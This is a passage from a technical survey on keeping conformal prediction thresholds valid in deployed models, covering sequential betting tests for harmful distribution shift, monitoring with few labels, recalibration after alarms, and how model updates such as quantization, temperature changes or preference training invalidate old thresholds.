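The middle figure for extra set size comes from a trade-off. To avoid breaking the cap by chance, a method has to keep some unused errors in reserve, and a reserve of L errors increases total set size by an amount proportional to L. The method also has to adjust its error chance to keep the reserve from running out or growing too large. These adjustments add about 1/L² to set size per case, or T/L² in total. The two increases balance when L is about T^(1/3).

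A method given the deployment's end time can use up its reserve by then, which lowers the final penalty to log T. The log T figure can mislead an operator who might stop early, because the method's expected penalty must be much higher at some earlier point. The √T penalty is the highest because it also includes random variation in set size at the worst moment of each run.

These increases in total set size are small compared with the length of the deployment. In a simulation with 16,380 cases, where a full set had size 1, the lowest achievable increase by the middle measure was about 5.7. Liu's method, which doesn't need to know when the deployment ends, added 18.9, or about 19 full sets.

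#### When the data shift

The cap still holds when the data shift, but the tradeoff can be far worse. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) considers arbitrary sequences of outcomes between 0 and 1. It requires the average interval to be at most mu times as long as the shortest fixed interval that would have covered 90% of the outcomes in hindsight. It proves that any method that meets this requirement on every sequence must sometimes make several times more errors than the target allows.

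Her algorithm starts with a tiny interval and widens it when errors exceed their allowance, so it makes errors while searching for the right width. If that width could be anything from 0.001 to 1 and mu is 10, there are three factors of ten to search through, and each can use up roughly one allowance of errors. A method that respects the cap on such a sequence must therefore use much larger sets. If a system defers on large sets, a hard limit on errors can lead to many deferrals just when conditions are changing.

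#### Long runs under the cap

Even the hard cap allows long runs of errors, because unused errors carry over indefinitely. The data-free strategy of 900 full sets followed by 100 empty ones never exceeds the cap, yet its coverage over the last 100 cases is zero. The cap allows 90 errors over the first 900 cases, all of them unused, and the allowance grows by another ten over the last 100.

An operator can apply the same kind of guard to a rolling window, for example by having the system output a full set whenever another error would be the third in 20 cases. No run could then exceed two errors, whatever the data. But if the model's errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, this guard would require full sets in more than a third of cases. A guard that allowed five errors in any 20 cases would require them in only about 2.4%, but it would permit runs of five.

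## Testing for harmful change and deciding when to recalibrate

A guard on a rolling window limits errors regardless of their cause. An operator also needs to know whether a bad stretch was due to chance or to a lasting change, because only a lasting change calls for a new threshold. Distinguishing the two requires a statistical test that can run after every case.

### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

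An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. Running it on 20 separate batches raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the operator repeats it after every case on all the data so far, the chance grows more slowly because the samples overlap, but random variation will eventually cause a false alarm.

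*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) measured the problem for companies that use one language model to judge another's answers. A common way to check such a judge is to compare its ratings with human ones over a rolling window, using a z-test (an ordinary test of an average). When the test was repeated at the 5% level after every new rating, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

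Dividing the 5% among all the tests keeps the total within 5% but makes each test weak. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider shares that shrink with the square of the test's number, so the hundredth test runs at a level of about 0.0003%. In their simulations, bounds derived from betting were tighter at every sample size they tried.

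### Testing by betting

A gambler could start with a wealth of 1 and bet before each case that the system will make an error. If the error rate is still normal, the odds are fair and the gambler's wealth can't grow on average. If the wealth becomes large, that is evidence that the error rate has risen.

With a normal error rate of 0.1, one fair bet multiplies the wealth by 2.8 after an error and by 0.8 after a success. The average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. More generally, the factor is

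1 + lambda(err − 0.1),

where err is 1 for an error and 0 for a success, and lambda is the size of the bet, here 2. If the error rate falls below 0.1, the average factor falls below 1.

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/delta, where delta is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a delta of 0.05, the alarm is raised at 20. If nothing has changed, Ville's inequality guarantees that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than one gambler in 20 reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1.

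The chance of error only has to be at most 0.1 at every step, given everything that came before, so the cases don't have to be independent. This condition can fail even without a shift, because a threshold set from 100 calibration cases may have a true error rate of 14%. A test against exactly 10% could then raise an alarm about a problem that existed from the first day.

Each error adds 1.03 to the log of the wealth, and each success subtracts 0.22. If errors rise to 30%, the log grows by 0.153 per case on average, so it takes about 20 labelled cases to reach the alarm threshold of log 20, which is 3.0.

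The size of the bet determines which changes the test can detect. This bet gains only if the error rate is above about 18%, so the test would probably miss a rise to 15%. A bet with a lambda of 0.5 gains at any rate above about 12%, but the test then needs about 40 cases to detect a rise to 30%. Operators rarely know the size of a change in advance, so many methods learn the bet from past cases. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a rule that sets a larger bet when the average loss so far is far from its limit, and a larger one still when the losses vary little. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a method that also learns how unstructured data may have shifted, looking for directions of change that a person can interpret.

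### Why detectors restart

The gambler loses money while the error rate is normal. Over 100 cases with the usual ten errors, the gambler's wealth shrinks to about 1/18,000, and the gambler has to recover that loss before the wealth can reach 20.

| Normal cases before errors rise to 30% | Labelled cases until the alarm | Errors above the normal rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 20 | 4 |
| 100 | about 84 | 17 |
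| 1,000 | about 660 | 132 |

Detectors therefore start a new bet at every case. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure tracks the most successful of these bets, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up their wealth. One of these endless new bets will eventually succeed by chance, so a restarting detector can't keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%. Instead, it controls the average number of cases until a false alarm, called the average run length. If the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises an alarm when the total wealth reaches c, the average run length is at least c.

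A cut-off of 20 would therefore allow a false alarm every 20 cases. With a cut-off of 1,000, detecting the rise to 30% with a bet takes about 45 cases, but this delay no longer depends on how long the quiet period lasted.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, find the same trade-off for detectors that compare estimates instead of placing bets. Their first detector keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit, but its delay can grow roughly with the square root of the time before the change. The second also builds estimates backwards from the latest case, and accepts occasional false alarms. Both need enough data from before the change. If the change comes right after the first case, no method can realistically distinguish it from no change.

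### Separating harmful change from harmless change

Some changes, like the redesigned taxi receipts, do no harm, and alarms about them would be a nuisance. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the model's risk has risen by more than the operator will tolerate. Risk here means the average of some bounded loss, such as the share of prediction sets that miss the true answer.

Their procedure, risk tracking, has three steps.

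1. Compute an upper bound on the original risk from labelled cases collected before deployment.
2. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times at once, as the betting guarantee does.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so if each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one of their simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 cases was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With the same 2.5-point gap, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm is raised when the operator can be confident that the average error rate since deployment is above 17.5%.

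The researchers tried this on images with artificial damage. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, shifting and distorting the digits was the only damage that consistently raised an alarm, although it looked mildest to a person. In another test, they built prediction sets for photographs with a coverage target of 90% and treated a loss of 5 points as harmful. The heaviest fog consistently caused that much harm, but light and moderate fog did not. People therefore can't reliably judge from how an image looks whether the threshold still works.

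Risk tracking has a similar quiet-period problem because it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 333 cases to pass 15%, with 67 more errors than normal, and statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every case. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* uses bets to test the current risk instead of the running average.

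### Betting on the scores themselves

Errors carry little information, since a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. A conformal test martingale bets on the scores instead. (A martingale is a process whose next value equals its current value on average, as wealth does in a fair game.)

Each new case gets a p-value, the share of scores at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects higher scores bets on small p-values, for example by multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.98 by 0.52. Under exchangeability the average factor is 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

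This test checks for any departure from exchangeability, so it can raise an alarm even when the scores have improved. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with weighted p-values, which use the same likelihood ratios as weighted conformal prediction. Its monitor runs two tests side by side. The first checks only whether the inputs have changed. When its statistic passes a set level, the system trains a classifier to estimate the likelihood ratios and uses them in the second test, which checks the scores. Together, the two results suggest a cause.

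| Test of the inputs | Weighted test of the scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which weighting can correct |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to correct, such as inputs outside the calibration range |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is less reliable when several things change at once. If the clinic's new branch has older patients and many of them take the drug that masks symptoms, both tests would raise an alarm, which the table attributes to a change in the inputs alone.

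Prinster and colleagues first tested the monitor on a harmless shift in a survey of medical spending. Coverage never fell below its 90% target, and it rose without weighting. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On photographs, very mild brightening set off only the standard martingale. The weighted martingale responded to moderate brightening without raising an alarm, and raised one when 70% of the photographs had the most severe brightening. The photograph results come from only five runs.

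The researchers also compared detection delays after a harmful concept shift, averaged over 200 runs. Tests without restarts had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and tests with restarts had an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Data | Weighted martingale, no restarts | Risk tracking, no restarts | Weighted martingale, restarts | Risk tracking, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
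| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, the martingale was three to five times as fast as risk tracking. With restarts, most of that advantage disappeared, and on the bike rentals the two were equally fast. An operator who uses a restarting detector can therefore choose mainly by whether the alarm should signal a rise in errors (risk tracking) or any change in the scores that the weights don't explain (the martingale).

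Early versions of the paper on the weighted test claimed that the p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct, but the researchers later found a counterexample with three cases. They added an assumption called bag sufficiency, which requires that once the unordered collection of past cases is known, their order gives no further information about the next case. This holds if cases are independent and their distribution changes once, as in the hypothesis that the monitor tests, so the experimental results stand. It would fail for a robot whose latest step determines what it sees next. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated likelihood ratios are correct, so a poor classifier alone may trigger an alarm.

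### Overlapping outcomes and systems that adapt

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Premise Is the Problem* that a martingale can fail badly when scores depend on one another. They studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead and make a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprising outcome raises up to 96 scores in a row, and the martingale grows repeatedly because of it.

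In a simulation where nothing changed, a test designed to limit false alarms to 5% should have raised one in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had a separate outcome, but in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed and correct, but it meant waiting much longer for evidence. On real data such as electricity use and traffic, the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs, and using only every 96th score made alarms far rarer.

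Han and colleagues also found that a system's adaptation can keep its own monitor from detecting a change. Their adaptive forecaster adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high, so the change was still detectable there. The same problem could affect adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges its prediction sets until the error rate returns to 10%. An operator who uses it should therefore monitor the errors that the old fixed threshold would have produced, or the scores of a model that doesn't adapt.

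### Monitoring with few or no labels

All these tests of errors or scores need true answers, which may be expensive or take months to arrive. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors, and track the share of deployment cases it flags. Suppose it flagged 12% of the original cases: 10% with large errors and 2% with small errors, flagged by mistake. If it now flags 25% of cases, and false flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, then at least 23% of cases have large errors.

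The guarantee depends on that limit on false flags, which nobody can check without labels. If the second model flags the redesigned taxi receipts because they look strange, it will raise a false alarm even though the first model reads them well. The method also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the same receipts get the same flags after the travel policy changes.

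The second model only needs to roughly separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts and only 11% of its alarms were false. The method did less well on census data, where the researchers trained an income predictor for each US state and applied it to other states and years. Only about 2% of the alarms were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm from such a monitor is weak evidence that the threshold still works.

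A small number of true labels removes the need for the assumption about false flags. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases and correct its mistakes with a few true labels:

estimated risk = average loss on the machine-labelled cases + average (true loss − machine-labelled loss) on the truly labelled cases.

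If the other model is too lenient by 5 points, the second term adds those 5 points back on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad that model's labels are, provided the truly labelled cases come from the same distribution as the rest. Bad labels still make the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering exam questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for risk tracking with the true labels alone. In an image test, it cut the delay from about 200 steps to 160. Stronger labelling models shortened the delay further, but most of it remained. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower chance would have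 made the delays longer.

If a language model supplies the labels that the operator treats as true, this judge may also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can arise in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the user feedback, and an alarm about falling ratings doesn't show which one is responsible. Yitao Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human ratings and has the current judge rate them again regularly. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings moves, the judge must have changed. A betting test on this gap detected a switch to a different version of the judge in 60 of 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When the judge got a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. If the test on this gap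 and the test for falling ratings raise alarms at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a product that got worse in the same week.

### What to do after an alarm

The system has already made extra errors by the time the alarm comes. In the example with an error rate of 30%, a restarting detector with a cut-off of 1,000 needs about 45 labelled cases to raise the alarm, which means nine more errors than normal. If only one case in ten gets a label, the same detector needs 450 cases and the extra errors rise to 90. If outcomes also arrive 200 cases late, there are another 40 extra errors. A more sensitive detector can do little to prevent those 40, so faster labelling may help more.

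#### Deferring in the meantime

The safest response is to defer every case to a human until a new threshold is set. This takes human time, but the human's answers can serve as labels for setting that threshold if they are reliable enough to treat as true.

A stricter threshold defers fewer cases but protects less. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small language models that choose from a list of options. The models were supposed to be wrong on at most 10% of the cases they answered. After an alarm, the system switched to the stricter of two thresholds from earlier calibration. The table compares this system with one that kept its threshold, over 50 simulated streams per row.

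| Cases after the change | Model | Share answered, without and with the switch | Errors among answers | Streams above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Qwen3-0.6B | 18.2%, 9.2% | 27.3%, 9.9% | 98%, 44% |
| Exam questions | Qwen3-4B | 66.5%, 59.3% | 16.0%, 12.5% | 100%, 84% |
| Customer requests of new kinds | Qwen3-0.6B | 14.0%, 4.6% | 7.2%, 8.6% | 20%, 38% |

On the exam questions, the switch helped but left many streams above the limit. On the customer requests, it removed two thirds of the answers and the rest were no safer. A stricter threshold can only help if the model is still less confident when it is wrong, and a shift can destroy that relation. (The two systems also used different confidence measures, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.)

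Automatic responses to alarms can also do harm. In the study by Han and colleagues, an alarm changed how the forecaster learned from new data for the next 50 steps. Some of the responses they tried could make the forecasts diverge, acted too often on clean data, or failed when bad data kept arriving. Because overlapping outcomes cause so many false alarms, such a response can damage a system that was working well.

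#### Reweighting or starting again

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can keep the old labels and reweight them. WATCH's combination of tests can support that choice, as can checking that the weighted averages match the new inputs. After a concept shift, the operator needs fresh labels, ideally about 1,000 for an alpha of 0.1.

Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new kinds of cases and set a new threshold for each kind from only 160 labels. This worked well for the customer requests, where Qwen3-4B answered 67% with an error rate of 3.5%. For financial news, it answered only 7.3% of cases and got 27% of those wrong. The smaller model answered about five of 400 news items and got two wrong. It also exceeded the 10% limit on the original tasks, with an error rate of 11.6%.

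#### Choosing which cases to calibrate on

A new threshold computed from the cases that set off the alarm would tend to be too high and make the system defer too often, even though those cases are recent and already labeled. An alarm comes when errors cluster, so these cases look worse than the ones that follow. With the bet that multiplies wealth by 2.8 or 0.8, an alarm at the 20th case requires at least six errors in those 20 cases. The observed error rate is then at least 30%, even if the alarm is false and the true rate is still 10%.

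Going further back can cause the opposite mistake. If half of the cases come from before the change, their low scores pull the threshold down and the system makes too many errors. The operator therefore has to estimate when the change began. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) tests every possible starting time up to the alarm and keeps those that fit the data. It also shows that no such set can be guaranteed to contain the true time with 95% probability if the detector is bound to raise a false alarm eventually, because after a false alarm the change hasn't happened yet and every time in the set is wrong. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) constructs such sets after an alarm from a conformal test martingale. In a simulation with a large change at case 500, the times in the set were close to 500.

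Even if the starting time is right, the cases between the change and the alarm are still a biased sample because they helped trigger the alarm. The simplest remedy is to calibrate only on cases that arrive after the alarm, though this lengthens the period of deferral. If these cases are independent of the earlier ones and come from one stable distribution, the ordinary error bound holds again.

The monitor also needs a new baseline, and its labels should be separate from those that set the threshold. In their fog experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 photographs to build the prediction sets and another 1,000 to bound the original error rate. A small baseline makes the monitor much less sensitive. With a standard allowance for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality, at a 2.5% chance of being wrong), the upper bound is 4.3 points above the measured rate with 1,000 labels and 10.7 points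 above it with 160. If the measured rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, a monitor with 160 labels would probably never raise an alarm about a second change that pushed errors to 25%. Tighter bounds would narrow this gap, but recalibrating quickly on few labels would still make the monitor less sensitive to the next change.

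## Why a threshold stops being valid when the model is updated

The operator may install a newer version of the model or move it to cheaper hardware. Users' requests and the right answers stay the same, but the scores change because the model computes them. The old threshold marks a position in the ranking of the old scores, so it is not valid for the new ones.

### Same tasks, new scores

Doula and Mühlhäuser write F(c) for the distribution of the true answer's score under settings c. Model shift occurs when F(c) differs between two settings even though the joint distribution of inputs and true answers is the same in both. They define this for one trained model, but the same reasoning applies if c stands for a version of the model.

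Reweighting can't correct this because every likelihood ratio is 1, as it was after the travel policy changed. The monitor that tests both the inputs and the scores would raise an alarm only for the scores, and would wrongly indicate concept shift. In the extreme case, every true answer scores 0 before the update and 1 after it, so the old threshold is 0 and coverage drops to zero.

A more realistic case is a model that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose half of the robot's requests are clear and half are ambiguous. On a clear request, the model gives the best step a confidence of 0.96, and that step is right 96% of the time. On an ambiguous request, it gives three steps confidences of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and these also match how often each step is right. With an alpha of 0.05 and plenty of calibration data, the threshold is 0.65, so the prediction set includes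 every step with a confidence of at least 0.35. The robot acts on the clear requests and asks about the ambiguous ones.

An update then squares each confidence and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is equivalent to halving the temperature. The three steps of an ambiguous request now have confidences of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01.

| Model and threshold | Requests acted on | Errors, all requests | Errors among actions |
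|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 0.65 | 50% | 4.5% | 4% |
| New model, threshold 0.65 | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| New model, threshold 0.75 | 50% | 4.5% | 4% |

At the old threshold, the robot stops asking and its error rate rises almost fivefold. An accuracy test would not detect this, because the top-ranked step is right on 78% of requests both before and after the update. A new threshold restores the old behaviour completely, since the update left the steps in the same order.

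### The audit of inference settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect on eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 settings, combining three numerical formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions, most with ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing a phone function). In the main comparison, the deployed model used 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5, and the coverage target was 90%. The table shows average coverage over the eight models.

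| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, the average prediction set shrank from 7.1 answers to 4.0 when the settings differed, and to 2.6 in the worst setting. The smaller sets made the system look more decisive even though it had become less reliable. Nine of the 11 other settings had a higher temperature, so the deployed model was usually more confident than the one used to set the threshold, as in the robot example.

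Coverage can also rise. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, it averaged 94.6% with thresholds from other settings and 90.8% with each setting's own threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts whether coverage rises or falls, but accuracy probably explains part of it. If a model's top answer is right in well over 90% of cases, it is usually right in the case that determines a 90% threshold, and extra confidence in it lowers its score. If the model is less accurate, the top answer in that case is usually wrong. Extra confidence in it then raises the right answer's score, often above the old threshold.

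The loss is smaller when averaged over all four deployment temperatures, because some deployed models are less confident than the calibrated one. With 4-bit numbers, coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% across mismatched settings and 71.9% at worst. But on DBpedia-14, one model's coverage averaged 22% when each deployment temperature was paired with its worst calibration setting.

These averages don't show how much harm a change of numerical format does by itself. Doula and Mühlhäuser tried to isolate this effect by fixing the deployment temperature at 0.5 and varying the deployed format, which gave 64.8% on MMLU-Pro. However, the thresholds came from settings at every temperature, so temperature could explain most of that loss.

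### Remedies for a known list of settings

An operator who knows which settings might occur can pool calibration scores from all of them. The error bound then holds only on average across those settings, and only if deployment mixes them in the same proportions. Doula and Mühlhäuser test two stricter remedies.

The simpler approach is to compute a threshold for every setting and always use the highest. Raising the threshold can only add answers to a set, so the bound holds in every setting on the list.

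The other remedy infers the setting from the model's outputs. It computes the 12 thresholds at a 5% error rate, half of the permitted 10%, and counts how many answers each would admit for the current case. A classifier uses these 12 counts to list the plausible settings, omitting the true one at most 5% of the time, and the system applies the highest threshold among the listed settings. An error can occur only if the list omits the true setting or the true setting's own threshold excludes the correct answer, so the total error rate is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

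The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro for the same deployment setting as before.

| Threshold | Coverage | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| From the deployment setting | 90% | 7.1 |
| From pooled scores | 69% | 4.4 |
| Highest of all 12 | 92% | 7.5 |
| Highest among plausible settings | 97% | 8.6 |

Inferring the setting gave the largest sets, because splitting the permitted error raised every threshold. For two of the models, the sets included almost every option. Using the highest threshold seems to enlarge the sets only slightly here because the deployed model ran at the lowest temperature and already needed a threshold close to the highest. The increase was larger for Gemma-2-2B on DBpedia-14, where the highest threshold raised the average set size from 3.5 of the 14 categories to 6.0, and inferring the setting raised it to 10.8.

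Both remedies need calibration scores from every setting on the list, so they offer no protection against a model version that doesn't exist yet.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers usually train a language model further before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and in preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. Moon (2026) compared these stages in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 500 multiple-choice questions and four open recipes for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Overconfidence, the average confidence in the chosen answer minus accuracy, rose by 0.093 from the supervised to the preference stage, while accuracy fell by only 0.005. Overconfidence rose in all four recipes.

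Preference training changed the models' confidence mostly as lowering the temperature would. When Moon rescaled each model's confidences with a single fitted temperature, the remaining calibration error differed between the stages by at most 1.5 percentage points. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers about as well after preference training as before. An operator who had set a threshold on the supervised version would therefore probably see more actions and more errors after preference training, and setting a new threshold should correct most of this. Moon did not test a conformal threshold across the two stages, so the loss of coverage is unknown. The four recipes are also related, so they provide weaker evidence than four independent ones would.

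Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as retraining. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. At a stated threshold of 75%, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added a sentence asking for a reply of a few words. The model decided whether to answer by itself, with no external threshold, but the result still gives an operator good reason to treat an edited prompt as an update.

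Recalibration can keep coverage close to its target while a model is still being trained. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction during reinforcement learning, recalculates the threshold at checkpoints throughout training. Across six benchmarks, coverage fell short of its target by at most 0.2 percentage points and exceeded it by at most 0.9.

### Old thresholds on new versions

Few researchers have tested an old threshold directly on a new version of a model. Dubey and Huo (2026) come closest in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, which gives a bound on how much coverage an update can cost. If the score is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for an answer, each version contributes a possible loss of

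f × (K + √(2K)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and f is an upper limit on the density of the scores. The total loss of coverage is at most the sum of the terms for the old and new versions. With f = 1, coverage can fall by up to 9 percentage points if K = 0.001 for both versions, and by up to 44 if K = 0.02. An operator can't calculate this bound because K depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown.

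Dubey and Huo measured much smaller losses when they trained 480 small models on synthetic data and used one model's threshold for the others. Average coverage stayed within 3 points of the 90% target. But all 480 models learned the same task by the same method, so they differed far less than two commercial releases might. The audit's 26-point drop on MMLU-Pro, which came from settings alone, with no retraining, is a better warning of what can go wrong.

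Thresholds can also differ widely between models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies four models that answer questions in rounds. With a shared threshold, an answer entered the prediction set if its probability was at least 0.000388. This cut-off fell to 0.000098 when Llama was left out of the calibration data. Even with a separate threshold for each model, Llama's coverage dropped to about 72% in a later round, against a target of 90%.

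An update can improve a model's average performance and still introduce errors on particular cases. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

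### Transfer between agents

A similar problem arises when an operator uses a threshold from one agent on another. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied this problem with a predictor that reads what a coding agent has done so far and stops the run once it predicts success or failure with at least 95% confidence. Cao trained the predictor on runs by nine models and applied it to a tenth, holding out each of the ten in turn. The dataset had 4,989 runs on 500 programming tasks. The 95% threshold was fixed and had no conformal guarantee.

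On average, the transfer looked good for predictions of success. The predictor's confidence was 96.6% when it stopped a run, and 94.7% of those runs succeeded. For GPT-5 mini, however, only 78.3% succeeded. In a stricter comparison, Cao corrected for each agent's overall success rate and used one predictor for two unseen agents at a time. The predictor's confidence was still 13.8 points too high for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes and 11.1 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures. Both errors persisted across different training groups and halves of the tasks.

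Cao found no sign of a general failure across agents, since the typical difference between two agents' errors was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. The two large errors also did not reappear on TerminalBench, a second set of tasks, although the predictor made no success decisions there for GPT-5 mini. A cut-off therefore won't necessarily fail on a new agent, but an operator still has to check each new agent separately, because a good average can hide one agent for which the cut-off works badly.

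Separate thresholds also improved coverage in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), which forecasts the public ratings of 50 AI agents with a target of 80% coverage. With a shared threshold, coverage for the 15 most volatile agents averaged 64.6%. A separate threshold for this group raised its coverage to 80.4% and widened its intervals by 22%.

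The researchers also tracked forecast intervals after a release of the coding agent Windsurf. Adaptive conformal inference widened the intervals by 35% within six hours and narrowed them again over the next 48 hours, while fixed-width intervals lost coverage. In calm periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the fixed ones.

This works when outcomes arrive quickly, as the hourly ratings did. If it takes weeks to discover an agent's mistakes, the threshold stays too low in the meantime. The ratings also combine benchmark results with downloads and online opinion, so the Windsurf example doesn't show how well a threshold on the agent's own decisions would recover.

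### Recalibrating before release

An operator who plans an update can avoid waiting for errors by following four steps.

1. Freeze everything that affects the scores, including the model, numerical format, temperature, prompt, tools and scoring rule.
2. Run the frozen version on the calibration inputs and label any outputs that the old labels don't cover.
3. Compute a new threshold from the new scores.
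4. Run the old and new versions side by side before the new one acts alone.

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) follows this order with a learned model and a policy that acts on it. The researchers freeze both before calibration. After any update, they must freeze both again and recalibrate on new cases for the guarantee to hold. A late prompt edit or a switch to 4-bit numbers would require the operator to start again from step 1.

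#### When the old labels are enough

Model shift is often easier to correct for than concept shift, because the right answers haven't changed. If each case has a fixed list of options and a known answer, the operator only has to run the new model on the old inputs, which takes computing time but no new human labels.

Old labels are not enough if the model writes its own candidate answers. The robot's new version may propose different steps, and someone has to mark which are right. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related system that splits a model's reply into claims, scores each claim and deletes the doubtful ones. A new version of the model writes different claims, so each needs a new label. Separate models can write the reply, split it and score the claims, so an update to any of them can shift the scores.

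Agents that take several steps need entirely new runs, since each action affects what the agent sees next. The calibration cases must also stay out of the new version's training data. If a developer trains the new version on old deployment logs that include these cases, it will do unusually well on them, which will make their scores and the threshold too low.

Recalibrating takes as many labels as the first calibration, and with too few, the operator may find no usable threshold. With between 60 and 350 answered calibration cases per run, Saeed and colleagues had to observe an error rate below about 2% to 3% among answers to certify a rate of at most 5%. In four of six runs with Qwen models, no candidate threshold met this standard.

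#### Running both versions

While the old version continues to make decisions, the operator can run the new one on the same cases without letting it act, and compare how often each would act. This comparison requires no labels. In the robot example, the jump from 50% to 100% would be obvious within a few dozen requests. The operator still needs labels to tell whether a jump comes from a better model or from overconfidence.

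A cautious operator could then let the system act only when both versions return the same single answer. Such an action is wrong only if the old version's set misses the true answer, which happens in at most a fraction alpha of all cases if the tasks haven't changed. This bound holds even if the new version's threshold is badly wrong. But the system never acts on a case that the old version would have deferred, so it gains nothing from the new version's ability to handle harder cases. It also has to run two models, so the rule best suits a short transition.

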